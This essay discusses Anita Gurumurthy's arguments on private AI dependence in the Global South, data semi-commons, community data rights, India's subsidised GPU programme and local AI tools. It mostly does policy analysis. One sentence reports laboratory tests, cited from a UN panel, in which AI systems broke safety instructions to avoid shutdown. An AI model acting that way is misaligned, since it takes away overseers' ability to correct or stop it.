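# Anita Gurumurthy on public interest AI and publicly governed digital infrastructure

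## Who Gurumurthy is and why she objects to dependence on private AI

Anita Gurumurthy researches and campaigns on the governance of data, digital platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). She is a founding member and the executive director of IT for Change, a non-profit in Bengaluru, India. The organisation dates from 2000 and combines research, field projects and policy work. According to its biography of her, she has served on the UN Secretary-General's ten-member group on technology facilitation, the High Level Committee of NetMundial+10 (a Brazil-led meeting on internet governance) and the Paris Peace Forum's working group on algorithmic governance. She has also co-led work on regulating new technologies for the T20, the think-tank network that advises the G20 group of large economies.

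Gurumurthy is concerned with the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which share a weak position in the world economy. Most of them use AI that companies elsewhere own and run. She thinks this dependence is a problem even when the products work well. She wants public interest AI instead, meaning AI whose purpose, ownership or rules put public needs before private returns. She held a version of this view before chatbots brought AI to wide public attention. According to IT for Change's *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective*, she argued in a keynote to a 2020 conference on AI, ethics and society that AI governance needed new frameworks for data ownership, data sovereignty and economic democracy.

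### What an AI system needs

A language model starts as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer uses the function to guess the next word in a piece of text, compares the guess with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the guess. After enough repetitions, the parameters capture many of the patterns in the text. The training text is the *data*, and the trained function is the *model*. *Compute* is the chips, data centres and software that do the arithmetic, both in training and each time someone puts a question to the model. Few organisations own enough chips for this, so most rent time on someone else's, and this rental business is the *cloud*. A model's developer can keep the parameters on its own machines and charge for each request, or release an open-weight model by publishing the parameters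 for anyone to download and run.

Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, name compute, data and algorithms as the basic inputs to AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by forty scientists and other experts, adds engineering talent. A state agriculture department that wants a chatbot for farmers, for example, may hold the crop records itself, but it rents cloud computing, pays per query for the model and doesn't own the chips. Any of those suppliers can raise the price or withdraw.

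Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as identity, payments and data exchange, on which public bodies and companies build services. Examples include Aadhaar, India's identity system, and UPI, its payment network. Digital Watch's *Collaborative AI Network* covers a 2026 summit session where speakers discussed making AI into the same kind of infrastructure. Gurumurthy supports the idea with reservations. She thinks India has partly grasped the connection between DPI and AI, but wants smaller actors to benefit too. The word "public" doesn't specify who runs the system or who profits from it, and in February 2026 IT for Change co-organised a dialogue in New Delhi on what the word should mean.

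### The diagnosis

Gurumurthy has set out her views in several places, often with colleagues. In June 2024 she spoke at a meeting organised by the Global Fund for a New Economy in Mexico City. According to IT for Change's *Global Learning and Strategic Convening*, she traced how AI was affecting economies and public sectors in the Global South. In February 2026 she and Nandini Chami, her colleague at IT for Change, answered questions by email for the news site BehanBox. Saumya Kalia's *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI* (2026) attributes the answers to both of them jointly.

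The third text, *Towards Regenerative AI* (Shobhit S., Nayyar and Vaidya, 2026), reports on a two-day meeting that IT for Change held in Bengaluru in the autumn of 2025 with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. "Regenerative AI" is IT for Change's name for AI development organised around decent work, diverse economies, plural knowledge and ecological limits. Gurumurthy co-wrote the introduction with the report's three authors and reviewed the whole text. The body draws together what more than sixty participants said, and being listed as a participant does not imply agreement with every position. The introduction therefore counts as her view, but the claims in the body are ones she let stand as editor.

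As a series of steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whole societies produce the data from which companies make AI.
2. Law and business practice let whoever collects that data treat it as private.
3. A few firms control the data, the compute and the cloud.
4. Countries of the Global South supply inputs and buy back finished services.
5. So wider access, or a less biased product, leaves the main problem where it was.

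In the BehanBox interview, Gurumurthy and Chami call AI "an innovation built on the collective resource of social data" and infer that society cannot let a few firms monopolise it. It is hard to dispute that AI draws on social data, but the inference is weaker. The United Nations panel describes human text, images and code as the basis of a model's early training, but it also lists interaction with the world and simulation as sources of learning. The more of a model's ability comes from those other sources, the less of it comes from society's data. A shared origin also doesn't settle who owns the product. A novelist, for example, owns her novel even though nobody owns the language it is written in. A further principle is needed to establish what collectors of data owe to everyone else. Gurumurthy tries to supply one with her semi-commons proposal, under which collectors could use data but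 not shut out others with a lawful claim to it.

The claim about law has two parts, one about published material and the other about data that companies hold themselves. Gurumurthy and Chami regard the use of published material to train AI as plunder of a knowledge commons, and they complain that debate over it has shrunk to copyright and its fair use exemptions. On company-held data, IT for Change and the Brazilian organisation Data Privacy Brasil argued in a June 2024 policy brief that digital multinationals keep it as trade secrets, and that trade-secret law has stretched to cover more and more kinds of information, even in non-commercial settings. If both complaints are right, a company can use what others have published while keeping the data it gathers secret, and that asymmetry is a better target for criticism than private ownership in general.

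The evidence that AI is concentrated in a few countries and companies is strong, and it comes from outside her own circle. According to the United Nations panel's figures for 2025, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies accounted for 91% of notable models. A single company has at least 80% of the world market in each of three steps of the supply chain: ASML in the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in making those chips, and NVIDIA in designing chips for AI. The three largest cloud providers together have more than 60% of the world cloud market.

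China is the second power in the field, and the panel finds that many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so the field does not divide neatly into a North that owns and a South that supplies. Gurumurthy's introduction reflects this better than the body of the report, because it refers to firms in the US and China, while the body tends to refer to the Global North. According to the introduction, Southern countries differ in having less bargaining power. They lack comparable data reserves and compute, and they face outside pressure when they try to use competition, tax or intellectual property law to shape the market.

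The claim about inputs and services is the least well measured. Shobhit S. and colleagues report a recurring view among participants that the South contributes data, labour, land, energy and minerals while model development and its profits stay in the North. The labour includes data annotation and content moderation, often on short contracts and for low pay. They add in the introduction that multinationals building data centres often get tax exemptions and fast-track approvals. All this is plausible, but they looked for common themes in session notes and recordings, and that method cannot show how much value moves in which direction. Measuring that would require figures for profits, wages and tax receipts in each country.

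Gurumurthy and Chami conclude that reformers should stop "focusing only on product 'bias'" and examine "the mode of production itself". This mostly follows if one accepts the earlier steps of their argument. In the same interview they also ask for continuous checks on AI products after release, but they argue that a fairer product does not change who gets paid or who decides what to build. Participants in Bengaluru gave the example of "Indic" models, which developers train on Indian data but which often still depend on cloud services, chips or designs that large foreign companies control.

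### Whether concentration does harm

A few sellers can dominate a market and still serve buyers well, and a dominant firm may keep cutting prices because it fears new rivals. The panel's concentration figures, including the 75% figure, don't measure price or quality, so they don't prove harm. The panel itself says only that concentration can let firms charge high rents and that it raises concerns about democracy and accountability.

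Gurumurthy has a better argument available, which is that dependence leaves public bodies exposed to their suppliers' decisions. Her introduction describes public bodies that adopt AI for welfare or criminal justice while depending on the vendor and knowing much less than the vendor does. Such a body cannot easily leave when the terms change. The United Nations panel likewise refers to the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". This kind of harm doesn't show in the price until the supplier uses its position, so it is hard to measure in advance, but it is also hard to dismiss. A domestic monopoly would hold the same power as a foreign company, and Shobhit S. and colleagues record that participants worried about swapping one for the other.

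### Cheap access as an alternative

A country with a fixed budget could build a data centre and train its own model, or it could buy foreign AI cheaply and spend the difference on clinics and schools. Some evidence supports buying. The United Nations panel reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved thousands of patients' sight because an existing care network could give them follow-up treatment. Teachers who did not use AI most often cited a lack of knowledge and skills. Neither finding suggests that the main obstacle was who owned the model, so buying may well be the better first step for many uses.

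Gurumurthy and Chami reply, "Diffusion is not an intrinsic public good." They point to what social media has done to young people, and they criticise India for valuing speed of adoption. They say Indian policy underwrites compute for domestic firms, opens public datasets to the market and offers tax incentives. India had recognised 161,150 start-ups by January 2025, but only some of them build core AI products.

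This is right as a criticism of governments that measure progress by counting users, and the panel agrees that access creates no economic value by itself. It is a much weaker argument against the eye clinic, because someone who wants to buy a screening tool is claiming only that this use of AI is good, not that the spread of AI is good in itself. Gurumurthy would have a stronger case if she focused on the long-term effects. The panel warns that countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing the chance to shape standards, help develop key technologies and keep their talent. A country that chooses cheap access now might lose the engineers it needs in ten years. Each case would have to be decided by how large that loss is and how soon it comes.

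Building AI infrastructure at home may not end this dependence either. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, observes that a domestic company can build a domestic data centre and still rely on NVIDIA chips, Microsoft and Amazon cloud services and OpenAI models. McNeil's wider point, that a policy can spread AI while making control of it harder to break up, supports Gurumurthy. A government is unlikely to control every layer, so it has to decide which ones it most needs to control.

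### Her rejection of "long-termism"

In the BehanBox interview, Gurumurthy and Chami ask civil society to reject "long-termism" and technological determinism, the faith that technology drives social progress. They explain long-termism as "the inevitability of AI's existential risks to humanity becoming a reality". Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or permanent ruin.

Longtermism usually refers to a different view, which global dis:connect describes as the belief that the future carries so much moral weight that it should dominate ethical decisions today. The article quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who puts an enormous value on lowering existential risk by a tiny fraction of one percentage point. Whether or not his arithmetic is persuasive, it assumes that people can lower the risk, which would be impossible if catastrophe were inevitable. People can also worry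 about AI catastrophe without being longtermists, since it would kill people alive now.

The scientists who raise the alarm tend to claim only that disaster is possible. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's report, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The report mentions laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid shutdown.

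An essay published by the AI Now Institute argues that talk of existential risk neglects how unequally North and South are exposed, and that such exposure can produce existential risks without a superintelligent machine. But unequal exposure is also a reason for Southern governments to take powerful AI seriously, as Abungu urges them to in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. The United Nations panel finds the South especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has fewer local defences. It also finds that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

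Gurumurthy's work is closer to this position than her remark about long-termism suggests. In the same interview, she and Chami warn that malicious actors could turn AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, against banks and welfare services, and they call for red lines on where anyone may deploy them. According to IT for Change's *Panel Discussion Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines*, she also spoke that month at an event on enforcing such limits internationally. Her complaint about ownership overlaps with the safety researchers' complaint about control, because private companies now make most of the decisions about safeguards. The two complaints conflict over open-weight models. A government that downloads one keeps its data at home and need not worry that the developer will cut off its access. But the developer can then do almost nothing to stop misuse,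 and the panel notes that users can remove the safeguards.

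## Data as a shared resource: the semi-commons proposal and community stewardship

Gurumurthy and Chami propose the semi-commons, which combines private use with shared access, as a rule for what data collectors owe everyone else. Their main statement of the idea is *Governing the Resource of Data*, a 2022 working paper for the Data Governance Network. They argue that when platforms keep data to themselves, competitors lose out, and so does the public, because much of the data's social value goes unused.

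### How the semi-commons would work

The proposal starts from the difference between a fact and the means of recording it. In *Who should govern our data?*, an article in The Hindu about the working paper, Cherian explains that data has three layers. The physical layer is the equipment, such as a soil probe and the server it reports to. The syntactic layer is the machine-readable dataset, such as a row with a field number, a date and a nitrogen level. The semantic layer is the information the row encodes, here that the field is short of nitrogen.

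Owning a soil probe doesn't normally make anyone the owner of the fact that a field lacks nitrogen. But if nobody else has measured the field, whoever holds the probe and the file can charge for that fact or keep it secret. In *Governing the abstract object of data*, a short 2021 summary, Gurumurthy and Chami call for institutional checks to stop whoever possesses the physical and syntactic layers of data from claiming exclusive rights over the semantic layer, which is the data's meaning. Other people can reach that meaning only through the file, so declaring that nobody owns the meaning would achieve little unless the law also gave them access to the file.

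The semi-commons proposal would create two entitlements. The collector would have a non-exclusive right to use the base layer of the data it gathered, meaning the unprocessed readings. Other users would have a right to seek access to the same data, on conditions that vary with the user. The collector could still make money from the data, but it could not refuse a request that meets the conditions.

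According to Cherian, the conditions depend on who is asking:

- Individuals can obtain the data about themselves, both personal and non-personal.
- Public agencies have "authority access" to non-personal data that private companies hold, if they need it for a legitimate public function and a specific law backs the request.
- Private organisations can apply for raw or aggregate non-personal data, on terms that fit the country's wider economic and social policies.

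Aggregate data needs safeguards that make its anonymisation irreversible before others can access it. The terms for private applicants give the government wide discretion, which it could use to help small local firms or to favour its allies.

Gurumurthy and Chami's example of a fairer data market is Barcelona, where the city government has been building a publicly funded data infrastructure. Residents use cryptographic tools to contribute data on their own terms, and local companies and cooperatives can use that data. Although the example shows that a city can run a shared data pool, it leaves open whether a government can make an unwilling platform hand over its data, which is the harder part of the proposal.

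### Why they reject the alternatives

Gurumurthy and Chami describe the European Union as giving individuals something close to ownership of their personal data, while treating non-personal data as the private property of whoever processes it. They object that this ignores any claim citizens and communities might have to the value of anonymised records and machine readings.

In *Economic Governance of Data* (2021), Parminder Jeet Singh and Gurumurthy, then colleagues at IT for Change, add an argument against letting people sell their own data. One person's record adds almost nothing to a large pool, so the seller earns very little. But a company can use the pool to learn how people like the seller behave and exploit that knowledge against all of them, including those who sold nothing. Each seller has little reason to consider a loss that falls mostly on others. The argument is strong and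 would hold even if individual ownership of data were easy to enforce. Their criticism of European law is more dated because it addresses the law as of early 2021, when the EU was still preparing a Data Act that they expected to set out rights of access.

Open data would let anyone use a dataset for any purpose. Gurumurthy and Chami think the doctrine that "data must flow" protects companies that keep data to themselves. *Socializing Data Value* (2021), IT for Change's set of papers for the roundtable where they presented the semi-commons, argues that platforms rely on the premise that data is nobody's property and available to all, but keep their own data closed, which prevents newcomers from competing with them. Releasing public data to everyone would also tend to help the companies with the most engineers and chips.

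Under voluntary data stewardship, a group pools its data and decides together who may use it. Gurumurthy and Chami say that the mainstream versions entrench unequal ownership, and Cherian adds that many countries of the Global South lack the infrastructure to run them. Singh and Gurumurthy object on more practical grounds that the largest platforms have no incentive to join a voluntary pool, though they have good reason to buy data from one. They compare such pools to the railways and ports of British India, which carried the country's resources away.

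Shared forests and waters are the closest analogues to the semi-commons. Gurumurthy and Chami accept them as a moral guide but doubt that the institutions that govern them would work for data. Data is intangible, and a single dataset can give rise to several communities, so it is harder to settle who belongs and who may decide for the rest.

### Community rights and India's proposal

A few months earlier, Gurumurthy had been more hopeful about forests and water as models for governing data. She and Singh used them in a discussion draft dated January 2021. They argue that the primary economic right to data belongs to the person or group it describes. This right isn't exclusive, but its holder decides when claims conflict. Collectors keep a usufruct, a right to use a resource and benefit from it without damaging it.

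This framework and the semi-commons would often lead to the same result, since both let collectors keep using data but require them to share it. They differ over who makes the final decision. A community with the primary right could block harmful uses and give preference to its own businesses. Under the semi-commons, legislation sets out who can apply for data and on what terms, so no single community has to act as the main claimant. That seems to help when the community is hard to identify, but to be a drawback when a real community wants to refuse a use of the data.

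Singh and Gurumurthy reject the objection companies would raise, that compulsory sharing takes their property. They argue that facts carry no copyright, and that trade-secret law governs particular relationships, such as the one between a firm and its employees, without creating a right against the whole world. They also note that platforms tell regulators that rivals are free to gather the same data, which is hard to reconcile with calling the data secret. They favor compulsory sharing even when rivals could gather the data themselves, because duplication wastes money, as it would to run a second set of electricity lines down every street. Their example is the detailed record that a company like Uber holds of road conditions and traffic speeds in a city.

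Sharing would not happen without legislation, in their view. Singh and Gurumurthy (2020), in *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law*, had already asked for a law to spell out the economic rights and obligations of everyone who handles data. A committee of experts that advised the Indian government then proposed something close to this for non-personal data, on the premise that "a community has the right to its data". As Singh and Gurumurthy describe its draft report, the right had two parts:

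- To prevent harm, any non-profit body associated with a community could complain to a new Non-Personal Data Authority.
- To obtain benefits, a trustee with enough technical skill could ask the authority to approve a "High Value Dataset". Everyone who collected the relevant community data would have to contribute, and any organisation registered in India could apply to use the result.

Large collectors would also have to register as data businesses and disclose how they gather and use data. The scheme would not cover data from sources private to the collector, such as records of a firm's internal processes.

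One published reply, *Response to Report by NPD Committee*, criticized the committee for identifying harms without working out how to offset them, and doubted that a new regulator with a broad mandate would be enough. The proposal doesn't appear to have become law in the form the committee wanted. By 2022 the government had released a different document, a Draft National Data Governance Framework Policy, on which Bailey, Shah and colleagues (2022) submitted comments. Mishra and Agarwal (2026), in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, still call the framework "emerging" and describe a government using many policy instruments, which suggests that no single statute with a working regulator is in place. Gurumurthy and Chami's 2026 complaint that India opens public datasets to the market also suggests that data has moved more easily from the state to companies than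 from companies to communities.

### An illustration: readings from 10,000 farms

Suppose a company sells advice to farmers and collects soil and yield readings from 10,000 farms in 100 villages. Gurumurthy and Chami care about farming. Cherian reports that they cite a warning from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, that private AI firms would take little interest in the sector because profits are low.

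Under the semi-commons, the company keeps using the readings. Each farmer can ask for the readings from their own land. The state's agriculture department can have the data to plan fertiliser supplies if a specific law authorises it. A start-up or a farmers' cooperative can also apply for the data, but must meet any conditions the government sets for private users.

Soil readings are hard to anonymise. A reading is useful mainly because it comes from a known place, and the place can identify the farm. The company could release village averages instead, each covering about 100 farms. These would hide most individual farms and probably be good enough for the department, but they would be nearly useless to a start-up that wanted to tell one farmer how much fertiliser to buy.

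The company might also ask for payment. Singh and Gurumurthy would normally refuse, because they argue that most data is a by-product of a service and costs little extra to collect. They make an exception for special investments, such as a network of small weather stations, whose owner could operate as a regulated utility and share data at a controlled price. Soil probes on 10,000 farms seem similar. Singh and Gurumurthy's argument about trade secrets is weaker here than for city roads, because a rival cannot sample a farmer's soil without permission.

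Singh and Gurumurthy treat the farmers in a region who contribute data as a distinct community. Under the Indian committee's plan, a trustee would manage the pooled data, and the regulator would judge whether the trustee was suitable and whether enough farmers had taken part. If a bank refused loans to whole villages because of their yields, a farmers' association could complain of collective harm. In their summary of the semi-commons, Gurumurthy and Chami acknowledge that representation is a difficult problem but do not name a representative.

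The company then trains a model on the readings, and the model predicts harvests well enough to sell to insurers. It is unclear who owns the model. Gurumurthy and Chami wrote in 2021 that "derived data and intelligence" needed further work. The entitlements in Cherian's account of the 2022 paper cover raw and aggregate data. A trained model is neither, so the company would presumably keep it. Singh and Gurumurthy's framework offers the farmers slightly more. Its usufruct seems to let the company, as the data's collector, benefit from the model, but the framework also includes benefit-sharing among its principles for community resources. The farmers could therefore ask for a share of the income, though the principle doesn't specify how large a share.

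This is a serious gap, because much of the money in AI comes from models and the services built on them. The company could fulfill every lawful request for readings and still keep all the profit from the model. The farmers' cooperative could use the same readings to train a competing model if it could pay for the compute and the engineers. That may be realistic for a small crop model, but it isn't for a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time.

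### Objections to treating data as a commons

The legal scholar Purtova (2021), who took part in the same roundtable, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. A common-pool resource, in the political economist Elinor Ostrom's sense, is hard to keep people out of and deteriorates as they use it. Data "held in common" is data that a group owns and manages together, and calling for this is a claim about how things ought to be. Ostrom warned against treating the two as the same.

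The distinction matters for Gurumurthy because, by her own account, data in private hands isn't a common-pool resource. Platforms are very successful at keeping others out, and Singh and Gurumurthy call data non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. They therefore can't argue that data needs shared rules to prevent overuse, as a fishery might. Their case has to rest on fairness, the waste of collecting the same data twice, and the harm that data can do to the people it describes. Those are respectable grounds, but Ostrom's evidence about how people manage scarce resources gives only limited support to a scheme for a resource that doesn't run out.

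It is also often unclear which community a dataset belongs to. A record of taxi journeys describes drivers, passengers, the residents of the streets and the city as a whole. Singh and Gurumurthy reply that many digital services have recognisable groups of users, and that the law can cover the remaining cases with a legal fiction, an assertion that courts accept without proof for a practical purpose. Courts already rely on fictions in other areas without much trouble, which supports this answer. The drawback is that a regulator ends up choosing the community. That choice is more than a technical detail for Singh and Gurumurthy, who prefer community trusts to outright state ownership because they fear unchecked government access to a society's data.

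IT for Change's *The Histories, Practices and Policies of Community Data Governance* defends the idea of the community more broadly. It treats communities as agents with interests and rights in data, and identifies three theories and practices of community governance that responded to concerns about power in post-colonial societies. But a group can have real interests and no fair way to express them. In the farm example, large landowners might run the cooperative while tenants and labourers work the fields that the readings describe. *Data commons* (Van Maanen et al., 2024) defines a data commons as a community that governs data collectively and sustainably. By that definition, a commons with an unjust community is defective even if its data is good. Singh and Gurumurthy concede that trustees could use their power to benefit only some people, and that the Indian committee gave too little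 guidance on preventing this. They call for stronger institutions without setting out a design for them.

Gurumurthy and Chami criticise Europe for assuming that non-personal data carries no privacy risk, but that risk is also a problem for their own proposal. A manufacturer can build a profile of a household by combining readings from temperature and motion sensors with other datasets. If they are right, giving more organisations access to non-personal data gives more of them the chance to build such profiles. The demand for irreversible anonymisation helps only if someone can tell in advance what other data a recipient will obtain. Singh and Gurumurthy add a community's right to object to harmful uses and the Indian committee's recommendation that collectors ask people for consent before anonymising their data. Both protections are worth having, though objecting after data has been exposed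 cannot make it private again.

### Data commons in practice

*Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem* (Méndez de Andés and Sonmez, 2026), written for the Open Knowledge Foundation, which promotes open data, examines communities that already share data. Gurumurthy and Chami supplied the research framework and Gurumurthy helped review the text, but the views are those of Méndez de Andés and Sonmez. They report 28 interviews in one passage and 26 interviewees in another, across 12 countries, and they chose the projects partly from their own experience. The interviews can therefore show what goes wrong and what people have tried, but not how common either is.

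They studied open science, open graphic design, and local government data in places with fewer than one million inhabitants. Local officials and activists described data that was missing, out of date or useful only for reports to the national government. Outside funders had paid to start projects but not to maintain them. Some small municipalities relied on universities to analyse their data, and the universities kept the data and the tools. Researchers complained that major institutions used their data without fair credit. Some designers had removed their work from Instagram so that Meta could not mine it, though many others needed to stay visible to potential clients.

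Other projects had put shared data to use. In Xalapa, Mexico, the city council, two universities and local residents worked with OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, to build an open collection of data on how people move around the city. CEVALE2VE, an open education project, adapted datasets from the CERN physics laboratory so students in Latin America could use them on modest equipment. In Argentina, the group DataGenero used court records from Buenos Aires to train AymurAI, a model that helps courts collect and publish data on gender-based violence.

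Méndez de Andés and Sonmez conclude that communities need the skills to interpret data and a say in how others use it, as well as open access. They recommend collective rights, including rights to analytic tools and to the data needed for local AI models. They don't settle who should own a model that a company has trained on a community's data. They see promise in data trusts and cooperatives, which can negotiate and monitor licences on a group's behalf. However, they say these are still at the prototype stage and warn that collective licences will need enforcing.

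Science of the Seas, a project with fishing communities in India, is the hardest case for the semi-commons proposal. The fishers decide what to withhold or blur about their fishing grounds, because their livelihoods depend on it. An outsider with a lawful right of access could seriously harm them, even if the data named nobody. Singh and Gurumurthy's community right would protect them better, because it would let them refuse access.

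None of the cases involves a government compelling a large platform to share data, so they don't test the central mechanism of the semi-commons. They do show what else would be needed if compulsion worked. A farmers' cooperative that won access to the readings from 10,000 farms would still need people to clean and interpret them, somewhere to store them, and money to continue after the first grant ran out.

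## What public infrastructure and local AI would consist of

Someone with access to a dataset still needs computers to process it and usually an existing model to build on. Gurumurthy wants more of this equipment and software to be public, and more of the AI that runs on it to be small and local. The two aims don't always go together, since a government could build a vast public data centre to train a single national model, and a private school could run a modest program on an old desktop.

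### What makes infrastructure public

Infrastructure can be public because the state owns it, because anyone can build on its technical standards, because everyone may use it on fair terms, or because it serves a public purpose. Real systems tend to meet only some of these conditions. *Understanding interrelationships between AI and digital public infrastructure* (Sengupta, Barbosa and Samdub, 2025) describes two such cases. Brazil's main federal IT companies promote a Government Cloud that relies on firms such as Google, Oracle, Amazon and Huawei for the underlying services. India's Open Cloud Compute project would connect many small data centres through common standards, so that a small business could compare suppliers and pick one. That network would be open but not publicly owned, and by May 2024 the project's 24 partners included Oracle and Dell.

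The definition of digital public infrastructure (DPI) that the G20 adopted in New Delhi in 2023 leaves open what public infrastructure would consist of. It covers shared systems that the public and private sectors both build and use, and it permits open standards without requiring them.

Gurumurthy and Chami seem to care most about terms of use and purpose. They want smaller actors to benefit, and in Kalia's interview they say that innovation for social purposes should not be "left to market interests" and ask what kind of openness a country needs. Gurumurthy had explained the worry in June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. In the transcript published in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #64 Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies* (2025), she complains that companies trained language models on Wikipedia and asks what happens if open-source work meant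 for her community ends up "servicing profiteering". Equal terms favour the best-equipped companies, as they do with open data, so a public system would probably have to reserve capacity for small users or charge them less.

In its 2025 white paper on public AI, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, treats publicness as a matter of degree. It assesses a system by its attributes, such as open access, by the public functions it performs, and by how far public bodies control it. This is more useful than a yes-or-no definition because a programme can do well on one count and badly on another, as India's does.

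### India's public GPU programme

The IndiaAI Mission offers researchers, start-ups and public bodies cheap time on GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The Indian cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years. Private companies own and house most of the chips, and the state pays part of the bill when an approved user books time. Abhishek Singh, a senior Indian official who spoke at the same forum as Gurumurthy, put the subsidy at almost 40%, which left users paying less than a dollar per GPU per hour.

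By March 2026 the pool had reached 38,231 GPUs, at about 65 rupees an hour, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). Government bodies had 78 of the 190 approved projects, start-ups and small firms had 76, and academics and researchers had 27. By August the government had approved 237 projects and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours, as the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

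Low prices haven't attracted enough users to India's GPUs. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes a senior official who said in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The August figure of 9.3 million hours also suggests low use, since 38,231 GPUs running continuously would reach it in about ten days. The shortfall may be smaller than this suggests, because the total may leave out time given to the companies building large models, and suppliers can take months to install the GPUs they have promised. In mid-2025, Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that two of the first ten suppliers had yet to deploy any.

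The government now seems likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world. In the next bidding round, which covers another 10,000 GPUs, it will buy five years of GPU time in advance and distribute it to applicants. That moves much of the risk of idle chips from suppliers to taxpayers.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that compute is the wrong thing to subsidise. He says it takes more than 40% of the mission's budget although its price is falling anyway, while data in India's many languages would not appear without public money. The idle capacity supports his argument, as does the scale of private investment. Yotta, one of the suppliers, planned to order 95,000 Nvidia GPUs (Business Standard, *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs*, 2026), about two and a half times the whole public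 pool. But the subsidy exists for users such as universities and cooperatives, which may still be unable to afford the commercial price.

By the Bertelsmann framework's criteria, India's scheme does fairly well on access and less well on control. One exception on control will be a large AI computer that the government has ordered for a state data centre in Delhi. But the government has also selected twenty proposals for foundation models, the general models on which others build applications, and the applicants will keep the intellectual property. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a plan for the state to take a small share in one of these companies, Sarvam, in return for subsidised compute. The share would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the reported valuation of $1.5 billion. It would give the public some return but hardly any say in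 who can use Sarvam's models or at what price.

The same problem underlies the criticism, recorded by Shobhit S. and colleagues, that "Indic" models often still run on large foreign companies' clouds. This criticism is partly out of date for models trained in the public pool, whose suppliers include Indian companies such as Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta. It still applies to the chips, which the minister responsible described as "primarily manufactured in one country" (News On AIR, *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*, 2026).

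Shobhit S. and colleagues would judge sovereignty by productive capacity, meaning what domestic firms, cooperatives and public institutions can make and maintain for themselves. This seems a better test than a brand's nationality. By that test, India's unused GPU-hours are a worse sign than its imported chips, because they suggest a shortage of people and organisations ready to use the computing power the country already has.

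### Open compute and regional sharing

The most detailed compute proposal from Gurumurthy's circle is *Governing Computational Infrastructure for Strong and Just AI Economies*, a 2024 policy brief for T20 Brasil by Jai Vipra and colleagues. Gurumurthy didn't write it, but IT for Change lists it among its own outputs. Vipra and colleagues ask the G20 to agree on three things: investment in open compute, no remote control of hardware without consensus, and a serious assessment of the environmental costs of large data centres.

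Vipra and colleagues use "open compute" to mean a market in which customers aren't tied to one supplier. Today a chip, the software needed to program it and the cloud service that rents it out are often sold together, and a customer who leaves may have to rewrite a lot of code. They want governments to unbundle hardware from software, fund open-source compute software and support open protocols for cloud services. They admit that this spending competes with health and education and may fail, so they recommend that neighbouring countries share facilities.

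At a session of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the technology entrepreneur Shikha Gitau put Africa's need at 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and said the continent had access to about 5% of that, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). About 285 GPUs running all year would meet that need, and India's pool could supply the same hours in under three days. The estimate presumably covers projects that are nearly ready to start, and demand would grow if compute were plentiful. Even so, it suggests that a modest shared regional centre could do a lot.

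Shaun Seow, who heads a philanthropic alliance in Asia, raised two practical obstacles. Signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds, and many countries require certain data to stay within their borders. The delay would spoil some live services but would hardly matter to a training run lasting weeks, so sharing seems better suited to training than to answering users' questions. The data laws are harder to overcome. India's experience also lends weight to a warning from another panellist, Martin Tisné, about "white elephant" data centres that stand idle for lack of relevant data, suitable models or local skills.

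### Local AI and the Kerala software

Local AI is Gurumurthy's name for systems designed around the needs and means of a particular place. She distinguishes it from localising AI, which adapts a global product to a new market. In IT for Change's summary of the June 2025 session, she gives it four dimensions:

- computing that uses little energy;
- fair governance of data;
- choices of algorithm that respect different ways of knowing;
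- economic policy that supports varied innovation led by communities.

In her talk, Gurumurthy made the energy argument first. She said that investment in AI had doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion between 2022 and 2025, about three times what the world spends on adapting to climate change. Chips are becoming more efficient, but she expected developers to use the efficiency gains to build larger models. She acknowledged the difficulty with her alternative, asking the audience, "are these smaller autonomous systems even possible?"

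For some tasks they are. At the same session Chami mentioned work with public schools in Kerala, a state in southern India. IT for Change's *Open Decentralized AI-based Assessments for English language teachers in government schools* describes a program that helps teachers assess spoken English, which they rarely have time to do in large classes. It works in three steps:

1. Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, turns a pupil's speech into text.
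2. Other free programs measure the vocabulary and sentence structure and look for grammatical errors.
3. Rules written by IT for Change's own staff turn these measurements into advice for the teacher, who can change the rules to suit the class.

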